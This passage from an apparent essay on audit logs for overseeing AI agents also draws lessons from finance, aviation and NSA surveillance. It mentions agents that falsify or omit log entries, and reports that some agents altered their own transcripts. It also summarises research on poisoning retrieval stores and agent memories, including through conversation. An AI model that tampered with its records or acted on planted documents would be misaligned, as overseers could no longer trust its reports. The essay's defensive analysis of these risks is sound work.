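Checking a chain means reading all of it, which is slow for a large log and exposes other patients' entries. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash remains at the top. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, the top hash, or root, is:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To check the third entry, an auditor needs only that entry, the hash of the fourth (h₄) and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the copy an outsider holds. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this check, so a log of n entries requires about log₂ n hashes.

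Even the full record would be small enough for a hash tree. If all 8.2 billion people generated one entry for every waking second, a year would produce about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries. Proving that one of them was in the tree would take 58 hashes, or less than two kilobytes. A similar proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

Web browsers already depend on a system like this. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to intercept traffic from people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Browsers such as Chrome now reject a certificate unless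 it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it.

A dishonest log operator could still show one tree to a website's owner and another to everyone else. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the roots they have received. Some newer systems use independent witnesses, which sign a root only after checking that the log has added entries without changing old ones.

Certificate Transparency logs make certificates visible to the website's owner, who knows whether they are genuine. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false one. In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, and traced it to the certificate authority Symantec.

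The hospital could copy this part of the system by sending Dr Shah a daily list of the approvals in her name. She would notice the invented one, which hashing could not have revealed. Checking the full record this way would be much harder. Anyone can look for false certificates because certificates are public, but most entries about people's lives would have to stay private. People could check only the entries that the index had correctly linked to them, and few would want to review a list of everything they had supposedly said that day.

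### What an intact log leaves open

Each entry in the chain links to the one before it, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. But if the agent falsely writes "approvals found: 1" at 14:03, the chain protects that entry just as it would a true one. And if the agent never logs the renewal, there is no break to show that anything is missing.

An auditor looking for missing events has to start from a record other than the agent's log. If the pharmacy's records show that it dispensed 1,000 boxes of blood thinner and the agent's log contains 998 renewals, two need explaining. Checking each logged renewal for an approval would not reveal the missing two. METR also started from a separate record when it sampled messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts behind them.

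### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for AI agents that uses a hash chain. Each entry states which agent acted, what kind of action it was and how it turned out, and includes the hash of the entry before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) puts an entry's contents into a standard form so that two companies' software will calculate the same hash, which is 64 characters long in hexadecimal.

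Sharif's draft also includes measures meant to make false and missing entries less likely. A system that blocks an action has to log the refusal beforehand, because a refusal logged only afterwards does not show that anything was stopped. High-risk systems should also make an entry before and after any action that changes something outside the agent. In the hospital, a crash during the renewal would then leave at least the earlier entry.

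The draft lets agents with the lowest trust levels write their own logs, but warns that they could omit or alter entries. At higher levels, separate software should observe the agent's traffic and sign the entries with its own key. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to falsify anything, but the hospital may have one if it runs both the agent and the recorder and fears a lawsuit. Because operators can change logs they control, Emirdag's *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026) has a third party hold the evidence. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) has the log's operator sign the entries, so the agent cannot forge them without the operator's key.

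To protect privacy, the Agent Audit Trail stores hashes of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning instead of the originals. If the hospital later hands over a transcript, an investigator can check it against the hash. If the hospital has deleted the transcript, the hash can't show why the agent renewed the prescription. Hashing also doesn't fully protect privacy, because somebody could recover a short message by hashing every likely message until one matched.

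Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. When the law requires the hospital to erase an entry, the draft replaces it with a "tombstone" that gives a reason and keeps the old entry's hash. The next entry also contains that hash, so software can accept the break. But the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's own text. An administrator could replace an incriminating entry with a tombstone that cites a privacy request, and an auditor would have to ask for the request itself to check.

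None of this is an adopted standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, also publishes drafts from individuals. Its status page listed Sharif's March version as an individual draft with no official responsible for it. The August version expires in February 2027 and, like other IETF drafts, should be cited only as "work in progress". In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF working group on following agents' actions across organisations. Companies can already build tamper-evident logs, but another company's auditors may need special software to read them.

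### False documents aimed at AI readers

The misleading note in the patient's file is a small example of a problem that security researchers have tested extensively. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues studied AI systems that answer questions by searching a store of documents. For each question they targeted, they added five false documents to a store of millions, and the systems gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

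The size of the store offered little protection because retrieval returns only the closest matches, and the false documents can take all of those places. The index would have the same weakness if it used this kind of search, however large the record was.

Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, also in 2024, planted false entries in the memories and document stores of AI agents, including one that worked with health records. The false entries made up less than 0.1% of each store, and the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The agents did their ordinary work almost as well as before, so routine tests would probably not have revealed the false entries. Shen Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could plant false memories in an agent by talking to it, without direct access to its memory.

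Zou and colleagues tried several defences and found them insufficient. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against malicious instructions and similar attacks. For most of the twelve, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Attackers who adapted to the defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Today's models may resist better, but an overseer should ask whether a defence's reported success was against attackers who knew about it.

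A more promising approach limits how much influence any one document can have. Chong Xiang and colleagues had a model answer separately from each document and then combined the answers. They proved that a small number of false documents would not change the result, though the method made the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions.

Taking a vote among entries suits questions that many documents answer correctly, such as the capital of a country, but oversight often depends on a rare entry. If one genuine entry shows that the agent found no approval and four planted notes describe an approval, a vote among the five gives the wrong answer. An AI auditor would do better to report the disagreement and show where each entry came from. The hospital's log entry should count for more than a note that any member of staff could have typed.

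The record's scope determines who can write in it. If it covers only AI logs, an outsider has to get an agent to read their text, perhaps in an email or on a web page. If it covers all human experience, anyone can add an entry by speaking near a microphone. A person could read out a false confession in a colleague's name, or an instruction for whichever AI later processed the recording. Checking hashes would not reveal the deception, because the recording itself would be genuine and unaltered.

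### When people dismiss true evidence as fake

Forgery also makes genuine records easier to deny. The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election* credits the term to the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron.

Some extra doubt about recordings is reasonable when forgery is common. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a hospital manager told staff to let the agent skip approvals. The record has a 50% chance of containing a recording of the instruction if the manager gave it, and a 0.1% chance of containing a forged one if the manager didn't. Finding a recording then raises the probability of guilt to 98%. If forgery becomes so common that an innocent manager has a 5% chance of appearing in a fake, the same recording raises it to only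 53%, so a guilty manager benefits from other people's forgeries without forging anything.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how well such denials work. Participants read about real politicians' scandals and then saw responses the politicians might have given. In some responses, the politician claimed the story was false, stressing how hard it is to know what to believe. In others, the politician tried to rally supporters against opponents.

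Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* reports that false denials worked better than apologising or saying nothing. But they worked mainly against written reports and had little effect when participants saw video of the scandal. *Cry fake news and gain support* reports that, in another of the experiments, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains.

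Activity logs are written evidence, so a company might find it easier to dismiss a leaked transcript than a video. If an outside body already held the log's root, anyone with the transcript and its proof could fact-check it by confirming whether it had been in the log. Video may also be less persuasive now than when Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments, because convincing fakes have become easier to make. Voters deciding whether to support a politician also have much less time and evidence than investigators do.

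### Content provenance in late 2026

One response to fakes is to label genuine files at creation. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes large technology and media companies, publishes a standard for these labels. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the picture, adds a statement about how it made or changed the picture, and signs both. If someone later changes the picture without updating the label, the hash no longer matches.

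The signature shows which device or program signed the file. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen. Devices can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. A missing label doesn't prove that a picture is fake either, because many cameras don't add labels and many websites remove them.

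Watermarks label AI output instead. A model watermarks text by slightly favouring certain words, which leaves a pattern that software can look for. Techdirt's *deepfakes* reports that Anthropic has started watermarking Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that Google appears to do something similar with Gemini. Watermarks would do little to help people judge the index, because AI would write nearly all of it, and a correct summary of a board meeting could carry the same watermark as an invented one.

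AI companies themselves do not expect labels to settle whether a record is authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes at an October meeting of the committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future, and that there is no universal way to verify content because each company has its own watermarking system. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Anderson also admitted that labels will never be completely reliable. Her admission is more convincing because she works with C2PA and so has some reason to favour labels over detection.

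### Court rules on AI-generated evidence

American judges normally apply a low standard when deciding whether a jury may see a recording, and a witness who was present can usually vouch for it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a working draft of a stricter rule, 901(c). Someone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

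The draft is meant to address both forgery and the liar's dividend, since a bare claim that a recording is fake would not trigger an inquiry. But in May the committee decided that it did not need to amend the rules for now. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with deepfake issues, about 1.6% of the 931 responses that Brinsa reports. The survey could count only fakes that somebody had challenged.

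Brinsa also describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a federal indictment. Nobody has shown that AI made them, and nothing in the public record suggests that forensic experts exposed them. The committee heard about the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

A proposed note to the draft rule lists signs that could justify an inquiry, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that most of the signs concern a file's history and surroundings, not how it looks or sounds. A full record could supply much of this history. Consumer recorders that keep a summary and discard the audio would do badly by these criteria, because the original file would be missing.

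The index raises a separate issue because its summaries and conclusions are openly AI-generated. Under another proposal, Rule 707, a party who offered an AI's conclusion without an expert witness would have to show that the conclusion was reliable, which would ordinarily require an expert. Furman's committee revised the proposal in May but did not advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it was more than three years from taking effect.

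Ontario's proposed civil rules go further and would make undisclosed AI-generated material presumptively inadmissible, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. For disclosed material, a judge could ask about the system, its training data and the prompts. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, gives the example of asking an AI to compare either an employee's productivity or their lack of productivity with that of colleagues. The second prompt invites a harsher assessment. An investigator who asked the index for "evidence that the agent ignored doctors" could bias its answer in the same way, so an audit should record the questions as well as the results.

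Canadian judges also received new guidance in October. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the non-binding guidance warns about both fakes presented as genuine and genuine evidence called fake. It cites a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

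### Overlapping records and shared weak points

A forger who invents Dr Shah's approval may also have to falsify other records that contradict it. The hospital's login system might show that she was not logged in at 14:03, and the operating theatre's schedule might show that she was in surgery. If a forger has a 30% chance of falsifying any one record, and the attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

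But if there is also some chance, c, that a single break-in lets the forger change all the records, the chance of success with k records is:

c + (1 − c) · 0.3ᵏ

| Records the forger must falsify | No shared weak point | 5% chance of a break-in that reaches them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

Going from three records to ten makes a large difference when the records are separate. If they share a weak point, the chance never falls below 5%, and the hospital would gain more from reducing that risk than from adding records.

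Records can share a weak point even if different organisations hold them. If the agent sends its invented approval to the pharmacy, which forwards it to the patient's insurer, all three will have a record of the approval. These records agree only because the pharmacy and the insurer copied the agent's. An investigator has to find out how each organisation learned of the approval before counting its record as evidence. Other shared weak points include a clock that several systems rely on and an administrator account that can change them all.

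Tamper-evident logs make overlapping records much more useful. If outsiders receive each log's root hash every evening, a forger can't wait for an investigation and then change old entries to fit. The forger has to falsify every relevant record at the time of the event, before knowing which records an investigator will compare. AI can make it easier to write a consistent set of lies, but it can't add them to an earlier day's tree without changing the root that outsiders already hold.

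This is an advantage of a wide record, though most of the benefit in the hospital comes from machine records. The login system, the pharmacy's stock count and the agent's log would expose many false approvals without a camera in any room. Video would help if a colleague had used Dr Shah's password, because the login system would then show her as present. A camera already covering the room with the computer could show who logged in, and the hospital would not need recordings of her evening at home.

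However much the record covers, the index is the shared weak point that is easiest to overlook. Even if ten separate systems held accurate, tamper-evident entries, one planted note could lead the AI that summarises them to report an approval that was never given. Checking the hashes would not reveal the error, because nobody would have changed the entries or the summary after they were written. An auditor would find it only by reading the originals, or by having a different model index them and investigating any differences.

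## Results from compulsory records in finance, aviation and telephone surveillance

An intact record may still be of little use to the people who search it. Governments have long required near-complete records of single activities, which provide some evidence of what large records achieve. US regulators can follow nearly every order to buy or sell a share. Air accident investigators can replay an aircraft's last hours, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent years collecting the details of Americans' telephone calls.

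Each case resembles one of the three jobs of oversight. Securities regulators use their record mainly to check trading against the rules, as an auditor would. Air accident investigators start from a known incident. The NSA wanted to find unknown suspects, which is closest to anomaly detection.

### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by several percent in minutes and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, had to explain what happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their preliminary findings to May 18 and their final ones to September 30, nearly five months after the fall.

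They had plenty of data. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC as saying that the preliminary report drew on data about more than 19 billion shares traded that day, and on the best price at each exchange, every millisecond, for over 7,800 securities.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the final conclusion. An investor wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on an index of large US companies. The investor left the sale to an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If other algorithms then passed the same contracts rapidly among themselves, volume might reach 40,000, and the first algorithm would sell 3,600 even though there were no more genuine buyers than before.

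In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that prices are about to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but the regulators' report had not mentioned him. Researchers still disagree about how much either seller mattered. So many things happened at once that afternoon that it is easier to work out their order from the data than their causes.

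### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The regulators were slow partly because no single record covered the whole market. The SEC could send brokers questionnaires called "blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades, so they did not show orders a spoofer had cancelled. Each exchange also kept its own log. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow and prone to error.

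According to *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, the SEC proposed a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. The exchanges reported only in July 2024 that it was fully in place.

Brokers and exchanges report to the CAT whenever they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. Suppose a customer tells a broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to another, then cancels the second order. Each firm numbers its part of the order separately. The CAT matches these numbers wherever one firm passed the order to another, and gives the whole chain a single identifier. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for AI agents that make deals across companies. The CAT also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading through several brokers.

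Staff at the SEC and at the exchanges' regulatory arms may search the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but only for regulatory work. They can see what an algorithm did but not the instructions behind it. An algorithm that cancels thousands of orders might be spoofing, or it might be responding legitimately to changing prices. An AI agent's chain of thought, which has no equivalent in the CAT, could help show which.

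The CAT also covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would not contain the 75,000-contract sale or Sarao's orders. A record of AI agents could have the same weakness if it covered only the activity that one regulator oversees and the agents also worked outside that area.

Even a complete record would need accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC wants most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two clocks within this limit could still be 100 milliseconds apart. Some trading algorithms react in less than one millisecond, so the record could show a reaction before its cause. Even so, 50-millisecond accuracy would have helped METR in the Hugging Face case, where its estimated times were typically off by 12 seconds.

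### Why the CAT cost more than planned

The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected, but not because of a higher cost per entry. The table compares the SEC's 2016 expectations with the number of events in 2024 and the budget that the exchanges first approved for 2025.

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion |
| Cost per year | $55.8 million | $248 million |
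| Cost per million events | $3.80 | $1.60 |

The later figure works out to about 610 billion events per trading day. ThinkAdvisor (2025) describes the CAT as tracking up to 500 billion trades a day, but that must refer to events, because only about 10 billion shares change hands on an average day.

The US options markets published 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025, nearly 28 times as many. Machines produced most of the growth, since no human trader revises prices at that rate. AI agents could multiply just as quickly, so a budget based on the number running today might soon be far too small.

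Under the current funding model, fees depend on the number of shares traded, so the firms that create the most entries do not necessarily pay the most. A firm that placed a million orders and cancelled them all would owe nothing for them, although the CAT would have to store every one. A fee per entry would give firms a reason to send fewer messages, but it might also tempt them to leave some out of their reports.

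The exchanges cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes further savings that the SEC approved in March, which include keeping data for less time and dropping functions that regulators seldom use.

### A $47 million fraud

The best-known result so far is a case against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at the investment firm Nuveen, and Alan Williams, a retiree. Billimek told Williams about large trades Nuveen was about to make. Williams traded first and closed his position once Nuveen's order had moved the price. The SEC put the proceeds at more than $47 million and said its staff had used the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to uncover the trading and work out how Williams profited.

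Any one of these trades would have looked like luck. The pattern emerged only when somebody compared thousands of Williams' trades with Nuveen's, so the case is good evidence for a record that links different firms. But the CAT could not show what Billimek had told Williams. Both men pleaded guilty, and ThinkAdvisor reports that the judge noted Williams' cooperation against Billimek. The SEC's earlier data mining also depended on subpoenas and cooperating witnesses to build a case, according to Fortune (2016).

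One successful prosecution does not show the false-positive rate, how many such frauds the older records would have exposed, or whether the CAT has deterred any.

### Names, codes and control of the CAT

The original plan for the CAT included collecting customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system a "honeypot" for hackers and a form of warrantless surveillance. In *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, Lofchie quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defending people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

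The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it let them stop collecting Americans' names, addresses and birth years too. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already had. Regulators now see a code for each customer and have to ask the broker for the name. Brokers usually have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request.

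Removing millions of names from a central database is worth a two-week delay, at least when the trades have already happened. The delay would matter more if someone had to stop an AI agent that was still running. The arrangement also works only because brokers keep their customers' names for their own business. Otherwise, removing the names from the central record would mean losing them.

The exchanges own the CAT jointly, and each has one vote. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, complained in 2025 that four groups of related exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay much of the cost and have seats on an advisory committee, but they have no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding model. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of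 the cost on to brokers.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Firms would send much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would pay (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public has until January 25, 2027, to comment. Several large exchanges and trading firms supported public funding, according to Legis1. The change would clarify who is responsible for the record, but it would also give one agency the data, the budget and the power to punish traders.

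### Flight recorders

Airliners carry two recorders in cases built to survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. US rules require modern airliners to record 88 kinds of measurement, and many aircraft record far more. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background sounds such as alarms.

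The recorders are most useful when the crew cannot explain what happened. In March 2015 a Germanwings airliner hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The voice recorder showed that the co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit, and the data recorder showed that he had set the autopilot to descend. The data recorder also showed that on the previous flight he had briefly selected the same dangerously low altitude while the captain was away. French investigators later learned that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him two weeks before the crash.

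A wider record would have included that recommendation. But the investigators recognised that pilots hide mental illness because they fear losing their licences. If airlines could search medical files, some pilots might stop seeing doctors, and the files would contain less evidence of illness.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are closer to the problem of overseeing AI, because an automatic system helped cause them. After the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, the data recorder showed that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In December, US regulators estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. As with OpenAI's alert in June 2026, the people in charge had the evidence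 but allowed the activity to continue.

The recorders could not show why Boeing had let the software rely on a single sensor, or why pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Congressional investigators learned more about these decisions from company documents and employees' messages. This supports the organisation scope, but Congress got the material by demanding existing records after the second crash. Boeing had not been required to record its engineers' conversations.

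Recorders can also fail when they are most needed. Both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people. Flying has become much safer since airlines began to carry recorders, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the recordings.

### From two hours of cockpit audio to 25

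Data recorders keep at least 25 hours of measurements, but most US voice recorders have kept only two hours of sound before recording over it. Two hours is usually enough after a crash, because the recorder stops, but often too little after a near miss, because the recorder keeps running after the aircraft lands if no one turns off the power. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight, and the recorder erased the crew's conversation before anyone switched it off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, said it had lost audio this way in ten investigations since 2018.

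Congress responded in May 2024 by requiring 25-hour voice recorders, first on new airliners and by 2030 on existing ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated the cost at about $196 million for new aircraft alone and $741 million if airlines also had to refit existing ones.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that longer cockpit recordings would invade pilots' privacy and make misuse more likely. A two-hour recording mostly captures one flight, while a 25-hour recording may include several crews who had nothing to do with the incident. Pilots' unions have also opposed cockpit cameras, which the NTSB first recommended in 2000.

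American law addresses some of these objections. The NTSB may publish a written transcript of the relevant parts of a recording but not the sound. A court that wants the recording for a lawsuit must first examine it privately and limit who hears it. The FAA's rules stop it from using a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. International standards define the purpose of an accident investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame.

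The limits don't always hold. Before the authorities announced it, a newspaper reported that one of the Germanwings pilots had been locked out of the cockpit. Two days after the crash, a French prosecutor named the co-pilot, using the voice recording. Pilots can reasonably conclude that the promise not to assign blame has exceptions, though it would be hard to argue that prosecutors should ignore evidence of mass murder.

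Many airlines also routinely use software to check measurements from ordinary flights for problems such as approaches that are too fast. Police body-camera footage was rarely checked this way. At many US airlines, only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can connect a flight with its crew. The FAA has agreed not to use this data to punish pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts. An AI company could appoint a similar gatekeeper, who would let safety staff study a mistake without telling managers which engineer had made it.

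### The NSA's telephone records

From 2006, a secret court ordered US telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records contained both phone numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not names or what people said. The NSA kept them for five years.

An analyst could start a search only from a number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The search then returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number has 75 new contacts, three steps lead to 75³, or about 420,000 numbers. The NSA started from roughly 300 numbers in 2012, so searches under this restriction could still have covered more than 100 million. President Obama cut the search to two steps in 2014, which on the same assumption limits each search to about 5,600 numbers.

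The NSA also broke the rule. In 2009 it told the court that software had been checking each day's calls against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard of suspicion.

After the 2013 disclosures exposed the telephone records programme, officials defended it by citing 54 terrorism cases in which surveillance had helped. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that only twelve of those cases involved the telephone records. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

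In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In most other cases, the records repeated what the FBI already knew from narrower requests. Finding so few suspects is less surprising given the base-rate calculation, since very few of the people in the records were terrorists.

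The Board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme. Its defenders made three main replies:

- Finding no American contacts was useful too, because it let investigators concentrate on a plot's foreign members. The Board agreed that this had some value but considered it too small to justify collecting everyone's records.
- The programme might have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had called a known al-Qaeda number in Yemen from San Diego. The Board answered that US agencies already knew about him and had failed to share what they knew, and that the government could have asked for records of calls to that one number.
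- The programme was a kind of insurance, and a few quiet years did not make it worthless. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argued that counting the plots it had stopped was the wrong test.

The insurance argument deserves some weight. If a plot that only bulk records could expose had a 10% chance of arising in any year, the probability of seeing none in seven years would be 0.9⁷, or 48%, so seven years without a success would be weak evidence against the programme's value. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any record, including everybody's conversations, and no result could count against it.

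In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with one in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of a suspect. The new programme still produced 534 million records in 2017, from only 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the new law, because companies had been sending records it had no right to receive, and in early 2019 it stopped using the system. The Board later found that the replacement had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

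### Comparing the three records

| | Securities orders | Flight recorders | Telephone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Nearly all US orders for shares and listed options | Instruments and cockpit sound on airliners | Numbers, times and lengths of most calls |
| Purpose | Checking trades against the rules | Explaining accidents | Finding unknown suspects |
| Who investigates | The SEC and the exchanges' regulatory staff | A body that neither flies nor regulates aircraft | The agency that collected the records |
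| Protection for those recorded | Codes in place of names | Limits on publication and punishment | Secret rules on starting a search |

Of the three cases, flight recorders have the best results and the strongest protections, while the telephone programme did badly on both. Protection may make a record work better, and it probably helps pilots to accept recording. But the difference in results may also reflect the records' purposes. After a crash, investigators know which recorder to open, whereas the NSA would have had to search millions of innocent people's calls however well it was governed. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

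The investigator's independence is easier to assess. Because the NTSB does not approve aircraft designs, it can criticise the FAA for approving a bad one. The telephone programme's value became clear only after an outside board with access to classified files checked the officials' claims. METR had a similar role at OpenAI, but only with the company's agreement, whereas the NTSB can legally demand evidence.

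### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Trading resembles the work of AI agents in that machines do much of it, at high speed and across many companies. But few things can happen to an order besides being placed, passed on, changed, cancelled or carried out, which is why the CAT can store hundreds of billions of events a day in a standard form. An AI agent's actions are more varied and might include writing a program, persuading a customer or editing a contract. An overseer could put the agent's payments and permissions into a standard form, but would need an AI to interpret the rest, which would be much less reliable.

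Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, but an AI failure may go unnoticed. An airliner also cannot alter its flight recorder, while some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one accident makes many later flights safer. AI developers replace their models within months. A lesson about permissions or alerts would still apply to the next model, but a lesson about one model's odd behaviour might not.

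Searching AI logs may be more promising than the telephone programme suggests. The NSA had only telephone numbers and call times, while a transcript shows what an agent did and often the reasoning it wrote down. Misconduct also seems to be far more common among AI agents under test than terrorism is among telephone users, so a larger share of alarms should be real. Neither difference helps much if the record covers all human experience, because the overseer would then be searching ordinary people's lives for something very rare, as the NSA was. Recording what people said as well as whom they called would give the overseer more evidence to search, but it would also expose far more of their private lives.

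## Who controls the index: political arguments and historical evidence

The NSA broke the court-approved rules that governed its collection of telephone records. Whoever controlled the index to the full record would know far more than who had called whom. Writers on universal surveillance have long disagreed about who, if anyone, could safely have such power. Most were not writing about AI oversight, so their arguments need some adapting.

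### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He imagines that somebody discovers how to destroy a city with materials from a hardware shop. He thinks more than one person in a million might want to do it regardless of the punishment, which is at least 8,200 people worldwide. Censorship would fail because others could rediscover the method, and everyone would already have the materials. States would have to watch people closely enough to stop each attack while somebody was preparing it.

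Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a set of cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. The estimate of $210 for AI to read a year of one person's video is already fairly close to $140, though it leaves out the tags and the officers.

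The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If 8,200 people each tried once to end civilisation, a system that missed one attempt in 10,000 would have only a 44% chance of stopping them all. A system that missed one in 100,000 would have a 92% chance. Detectors that miss less usually raise more false alarms, which would already be a serious problem in a search of everyone's lives.

Much therefore depends on how many people want to cause a global catastrophe. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few do. If it is one person in a hundred million, there are 82 of them worldwide, and the less reliable system would have a 99% chance of stopping them all. Narrower measures might also be enough. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial ones, such as tracking dangerous biological materials.

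Bostrom concedes that the same system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who was different. Even on standby, it would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He also suggests a design in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it.

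He does not conclude that anyone should build it. He offers one reason in favour and says little about the reasons against, because he thinks people already know them. Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that stronger governance may also have unnoticed dangers, and that we should look for them just as hard.

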